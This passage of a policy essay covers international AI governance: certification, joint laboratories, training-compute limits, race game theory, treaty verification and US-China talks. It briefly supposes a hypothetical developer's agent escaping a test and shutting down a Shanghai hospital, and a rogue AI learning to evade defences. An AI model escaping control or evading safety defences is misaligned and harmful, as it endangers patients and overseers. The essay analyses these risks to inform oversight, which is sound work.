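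The penalty is credible because the United States can manage without a few new Mexican flights, but Europe would find it much harder to manage without American AI. If Congress refused to meet the standard, the other members would have to either cut off their own hospitals and businesses from the best models or abandon the rule. The scheme therefore puts the most pressure on small countries, though it could still stop them from becoming refuges for reckless developers. Banning goods made with uncertified AI would be even harder, because a customs officer cannot tell by looking at a toy which model helped design it.

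Certification can also treat poorer countries unfairly. The Financial Action Task Force, a body of about 40 members that fights money laundering, keeps a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Its standards are not legally binding, but a 2021 IMF working paper found that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Many listed countries are not full members and have only indirect influence over the standards. An AI organisation could avoid this by giving every country a vote on the rules and paying for regulators in countries that cannot afford them.

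This design leaves national parliaments the most room, because each can choose how to meet the common standard. Other treaties suggest ways to involve citizens too. In the International Labour Organization, each country has four delegates who can vote against each other: two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. The Aarhus Convention, a European treaty on environmental rights, lets members of the public complain to an international committee that a state is breaking the rules. A similar procedure for AI could let a nurse report that her government, though certified, had never inspected Northlake.

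### A joint laboratory

Other proposals would have governments build frontier AI together. The usual model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that 12 European countries founded in 1954. Each CERN member pays according to its national income but has one vote on the governing council. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further, proposing a global moratorium on developing the most advanced AI anywhere except in one multinational laboratory.

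Because Bengio objects to putting so much power in one place, he proposed a network of defensive laboratories in several democracies. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set their safety standards and perhaps pool computing power and some of the money. The rules would forbid members to use the results for military or economic dominance. The laboratories would share any safe uses they found for their discoveries, in medicine for example, with universities and industry.

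He rejects a commercial laboratory because investors would push it to expand its market and keep its discoveries from rivals. It might also avoid the safest designs, since an AI that cannot act on its own has fewer commercial uses. Money from a single government could come with military demands, so he wants the democracies to negotiate the funding together.

A network of laboratories has more chances to lose control of a system than a single laboratory does. If each of five laboratories had a 2 per cent chance of losing control in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent. Bengio relies on the other four to fight back, so his plan is safer than a single laboratory only if defence works well enough to outweigh the additional accidents, and nobody knows whether it would.

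Money is another obstacle. CERN costs its members a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, while the stricter check in the FRONTIER Act would apply to developers that had spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. In a small step towards cooperation, Canada and Germany have named an organisation that Bengio founded within the Quebec institute Mila as a possible area for joint work, according to the AI Governance Tracker.

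Democratic control would be difficult because Bengio wants the defensive research kept secret, so that neither criminals nor a rogue AI can learn to evade the defences. Voters in the member countries would be paying for very powerful systems they could not examine. A committee of legislators from all the member countries, with access to the secret work, could oversee it on the voters' behalf. The civil-society directors Bengio proposed to the Senate could also sit on the umbrella organisation's board.

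Countries outside the group would depend on its goodwill. Bengio wants the umbrella organisation to work with a globally representative body that sets safety rules for all countries, including non-democracies. He would also link it to an institution such as the UN, to prevent a few rich countries from gaining power at the Global South's expense. He does not specify what poorer states could do through that link. A right to use the medical results would help them, but a vote on what the laboratories build would give them much more control.

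### A limit on training

A treaty could instead forbid training models above a certain size. Developers would need an enormous number of chips to exceed the limit, so governments could check compliance by monitoring chips. Some supporters would allow exceptions for projects under international supervision. Others, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, want a limit well below the size of today's frontier models.

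A fixed limit on training compute would soon become too loose. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months because developers had found better methods. If that trend continued, a treaty limit of 10^26 operations set in 2027 would, after three more halvings, allow developers in 2029 to train a model that would have needed 8 × 10^26 operations when the treaty began. To hold capabilities steady, the parties would have to cut the limit to about 1.25 × 10^25.

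Governments could hardly negotiate a new AI treaty every two years. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, offers a solution. If its parties fail to reach consensus, they can vote to tighten controls on the listed chemicals, and the change binds every party without new ratification. The vote needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries and most of the others. The protocol also restricts trade with countries that have not joined and has a fund that helps developing countries pay for compliance.

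The same voting rule would let poorer states block an AI limit that served only rich ones. But it would also let diplomats tighten a country's law without a vote in its parliament. Legislators could guard against this by fixing in advance how far the limit may move without their approval.

Giving every state an equal vote only roughly approximates democracy, since San Marino would count for as much as India. Weighting votes by population would correct this, but it would also give great influence to the government of China, which its citizens cannot vote out. An authority that can forbid AI training anywhere could misuse that power to protect the countries already in the lead, so people who distrust global bodies have good reason to ask who would control this one. The risk would be smaller if the authority could enforce only a published numerical limit and states could challenge its decisions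 before an international court.

A limit on training would not cover every danger. Developers can make an existing model more capable by giving it better tools or more time to work on a problem, and the treaty would not affect copies of Heron that already existed.

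## Why countries find joint oversight hard to build

Many governments say people must stay in control of AI, but none wants to be the only one to slow down. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that each company can slow its own work but not its rivals', and that countries are in the same position. They cite Dario Amodei's view that democracies feel they must keep a lead over China, which limits how far they can slow down even if they cooperate.

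### A race between two countries

Suppose two countries, A and B, must each decide whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back until they know how to control it. In the table, the first number in each pair shows how good the outcome is for A, and the second how good it is for B.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If country B holds back, country A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back does not solve the problem, because each country gains 1 by breaking the promise.

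A treaty that punishes cheats can solve this problem. If inspectors catch a racing country with probability p, and the penalty is F, A can expect 4 − pF from racing while B holds back. Holding back gives A 3, so it is the better choice when pF is greater than 1. Inspectors therefore need more than a 20 per cent chance of catching a cheat if the penalty is 5, and more than 50 per cent if it is 2. A heavy penalty can therefore work even when inspection is far from perfect, but few countries could impose one on the United States or China without hurting themselves.

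The game also changes if both countries believe that racing endangers the country that does it. Suppose that racing, by one country or both, creates a risk of losing control of AI that lowers each country's payoff by 1.5. A country that races alone now gets 2.5, which is less than the 3 it gets if both hold back. But if B races, the danger exists whatever A does, and A still does better by racing (0.5) than by holding back (−0.5). Each country therefore wants to do what the other does. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will. Inspections can help even without a penalty, because they give each side a reason to trust the other.

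This works only if both governments believe in the danger. If B does not, it will race, and A will follow.

### When knowing a rival's progress is dangerous

More information does not always make a race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

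In a simple model, two teams each consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and their capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1. If neither knows either team's capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both know both capabilities and one team is ahead by 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, because if it took more care, the other team could overtake it by cutting precautions. The chance of disaster is then 80 per cent. A lead of 0.8 would reduce it to 20 per cent, but close races are more common than large leads, and the average chance of disaster over all possible leads is 67 per cent.

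The result depends on the strong assumptions that the first team to finish wins everything, precautions always slow a team down, and the teams cannot make a binding agreement. It also assumes that the teams hate losing. If they minded a rival's victory only a quarter as much, a team with a lead of 0.2 could choose a safety level of 0.8. The teams in the model learn about each other's capabilities but not each other's precautions. An inspectorate could reduce the danger by reporting whether each country was keeping the rules without revealing how close it was to the next breakthrough.

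### What inspectors could check

Hardware is the easiest part of frontier AI to inspect. A training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which California's disclosure law starts to apply, would take about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 100 days. They would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. Satellite images can show buildings and cooling equipment on that scale, and electricity companies know who their largest customers are.

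A government can find a data centre in another country without learning what its owner does there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI development and use, including security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. A monitoring device could record the data passing between chips. A computer that both governments trusted could then repeat a random sample of the work and compare the results with what the developer had declared.

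The sample could be small. Suppose Northlake, the hypothetical developer of Heron, divides its record of a training run into thousands of segments and falsifies 1 per cent of them. Checking 23 random segments would give inspectors a 21 per cent chance of finding a false one, just enough to deter cheating if the penalty is 5. Checking 300 would raise that chance to 95 per cent. But Baker and colleagues warn that some of the equipment has yet to be built or thoroughly tested, and that it would need safeguards against abuse.

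| What a treaty might cover | How inspectors could check it | How a country could evade the check |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images, electricity records, visits | Spread the chips over many small sites |
| AI chips | Factory records, serial numbers, location checks | Smuggle chips, or make them secretly |
| Large training runs | Repeating a sample of the declared work | Train at an undeclared site |
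| Copies of a finished model | No reliable method | Copy the weights to an ordinary storage device |
| Better training methods | Interviews and whistleblowers | Keep the research team small and loyal |

Governments do not yet keep good track of chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export rules. Their central estimate was 140,000, almost five times as many as the run described above would need. Later in 2025 Nvidia developed software that customers could use to confirm roughly where their chips were. China might not accept such software. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "back doors" in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there were any.

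China is also making more of its own chips, which would not appear in an American company's records, so inspectors would need access to chip factories in both countries' supply chains. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy, and that he thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind.

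A stricter treaty would need more intrusive checks. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft that would have governments monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Two servers can hold 16 H100s, so satellites would not help find a group that small.

### The talks between the United States and China

No treaty of this kind is under negotiation, but the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have begun to talk. In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to fire nuclear weapons. According to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, little further cooperation followed until Xi and President Trump agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI.

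The US and Chinese governments announced the details of their AI dialogue after Xi's visit to Washington in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical. Officials would discuss the risks and benefits of AI, and the governments would set up a channel to notify each other of AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called them the "AI Dialogue". Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who also run the two countries' trade talks, lead the dialogue. China's commerce ministry said on 28 September that they had held the first session and would hold another by the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

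The United States and China have different aims. On 23 October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected something narrower, an exchange of good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that in September Trump had been reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

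Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails, the incident channel or the November session, so it does not show whether the channel or the session has gone ahead. In that account, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control.

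An incident channel could be useful even if the guardrails fail. If one of Northlake's agents escaped from a test and shut down a hospital in Shanghai, Chinese officials could see that the attack came from American servers, but not whether the American government had ordered it. A call to Washington could prevent retaliation, provided someone there knew the answer.

The United States and China are probably not yet ready to report AI incidents to each other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. The United States has only state reporting laws. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) adds that neither government has an institution that combines the ability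 to test models with authority over national security. Finance officials can arrange a meeting, but they will need engineers to explain what an AI agent has done.

Triolo also hopes the dialogue could define red lines on subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* considers this too ambitious for now and recommends frequent contact between technical experts, without treating the talks as a negotiation. This plan would not change the payoffs in the race, because it includes neither inspections nor penalties, but it could change what each side believes about the danger. Sharing methods for testing models also reveals less about a country's progress than sharing the test scores.

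### Companies beyond a regulator's reach

A developer that dislikes one country's rules can do some of its work in another. Chinese companies have got around American export rules by renting computing power in other countries. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tried to stop them. Its new rule requires companies headquartered outside the United States to get a licence before shipping advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

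The same thing could happen to safety rules. If Britain required a six-month test of Heron and Canada did not, Northlake could train and release the model from Canada. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, call this "regulatory venue shopping" and recommend that countries make their rules overlap. Google's charitable arm funded their study, and large companies would find consistent rules convenient. Regulators would benefit too, because a company would gain less by moving.

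Rules that are consistent across countries can still be weak. How much this matters depends largely on whether the rules set a minimum that countries may exceed, as with federal and state laws in the United States. A country or bloc with a large market can also act alone, as the EU does by applying its AI Act to any company that offers a model in the EU. Neither approach covers a model that a developer keeps for its own use in a country without rules.

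### Military secrecy

Armed forces have the strongest reasons to hide what their AI can do. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

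The wording is also loose. Bessent referred to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", which are very different promises. It's unclear how much a human must do. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour on a computer's recommendation is involved in every decision, but with 18 seconds for each, she can hardly judge them.

Rivals have opened secret sites to each other before. In 1987, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile bases. But inspectors cannot count the decisions a commander leaves to software the way they counted missiles. Rival armed forces could more realistically start by exchanging written rules on which decisions need a person's approval and how long that person must have to decide. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there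 are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Officers from both sides could work through such scenarios without revealing their systems.

### Distrust of the United Nations

China wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, as its foreign ministry repeated in September (Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and his government voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI.

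Distrust of the UN extends beyond the United States. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that UN bodies compete for shrinking donations and sometimes lobby governments to give them more responsibility and other UN bodies less. When governments created the scientific panel, they limited the UN's role to administrative support. They also did not want the UN's office for digital technologies to run the panel's secretariat alone.

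A separate organisation with its own treaty could avoid some of these quarrels. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons works with the UN but has its own members and budget. The United States, China and Russia belong to it, and by July 2023 its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that members had declared. They could not confirm the destruction of weapons that a government had hidden, and Syria used chemical weapons after joining. Still, the organisation shows that governments that distrust each other can accept inspectors when the task is narrow.

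### Seats and chips for poorer countries

Most countries have no frontier developer, and they have little say over the countries that do. Under the November chip rule, for example, a Brazilian company may need a licence for chips that an American company can install in the same city without one. WGCU reports that Trump also wants to stop American companies from building data centres abroad. Countries that hoped to host them would then have less computing power of their own, and fewer people who know how to inspect a frontier model.

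Countries also have unequal influence over institutions, and rich and poor countries disagree about the remedy. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to give the UN panel some guidance and have more say in choosing its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed this because they feared political interference. But a government without universities or companies at the frontier of AI has few other ways to influence the panel.

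The problem is most acute in Wang Yi's proposal for globally applicable rules, because two governments would be discussing rules for about 190 others. They could at least submit any draft to the UN's Global Dialogue before expecting others to follow it. They could also offer a bargain in which a country that let international inspectors into its data centres would automatically receive the chip licences it now has to request. This would reward openness and spread computing power more widely. However, the United States would have to give up some of its control over who gets the chips, and it has shown no interest in doing so.

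### Disagreement about the danger

In Shenzhen, Trump described AI as "almost completely good", with some "bad elements" that need watching. A few days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity might not keep control of systems a thousand times more capable than people. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

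Such differences matter a great deal in the two-country game. If one country holds back, the other does best to hold back too only if it thinks the expected damage to itself from racing is greater than 1. Suppose a catastrophe would do damage of 100. A government that puts its probability at 20 per cent expects to lose 20 and has strong reason to sign a treaty, while one that puts it at 0.1 per cent expects to lose 0.1 and will see the same treaty as a trick to slow it down.

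Discussion alone may not resolve disagreement about how dangerous AI is. In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had people who were worried about AI debate sceptics for weeks. Afterwards, the typical worried participant still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20 per cent, and the typical sceptic put it at about 0.1 per cent.

Governments could instead agree now on what they would do if a particular event occurred. For example, two governments might promise to suspend tests of a type of agent if an agent of that type broke into a foreign hospital's computer systems. A sceptic can accept this easily because she does not expect to have to act on it. The governments would need to define the event precisely, because each would have a reason to argue afterwards that what its own agent did fell outside the definition.

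### The case against global oversight

Some people think that countries should not overcome these obstacles, because a global overseer would be worse than none. The investor Peter Thiel has argued that fear of technological disaster could lead people to accept a totalitarian world government. A body that could inspect every large computer and switch off the ones that broke its rules would be valuable to any government that wanted to control its own citizens or its neighbours.

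Autocracies already use their votes in international bodies to protect themselves. In October 2022, the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating a UN report on abuses in China's Xinjiang region. An AI agency with a similar membership might thoroughly examine developers in democracies but not those in China.

An agency that only checked data centres against a published limit would be harder to abuse, because it would not need to know what people write to chatbots. Its founders could forbid it from collecting such information and let any member leave if it did. No rule can fully prevent abuse, but an unregulated race could also end with an autocracy in control of the most powerful AI.

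The opposite complaint is that global rules would protect the countries already ahead. Asia Times quotes a commentator named Chen, who believes the United States is using its talks with China to impose rules that would lock other nations into "permanent disadvantage". American statements and policy lend this view some support. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, and the chip rule is also meant to preserve that lead.

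A treaty that limits the computation used to train AI models could preserve one country's lead, even if nobody intended it to. If American developers had already trained models with 10^27 operations when a limit of 10^26 took effect, they could keep using those models while nobody else could build models to match them. To prevent this, the treaty would also have to restrict the use of existing models or give other countries access to them.

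Countries without nuclear weapons accepted a similar inequality in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in return for the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so the countries without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it lapse. An AI treaty could instead expire every five years unless a majority of the countries without frontier developers voted to renew it. Those countries would keep their bargaining power, but the leading countries would have less reason to dismantle anything for a treaty that might soon end.
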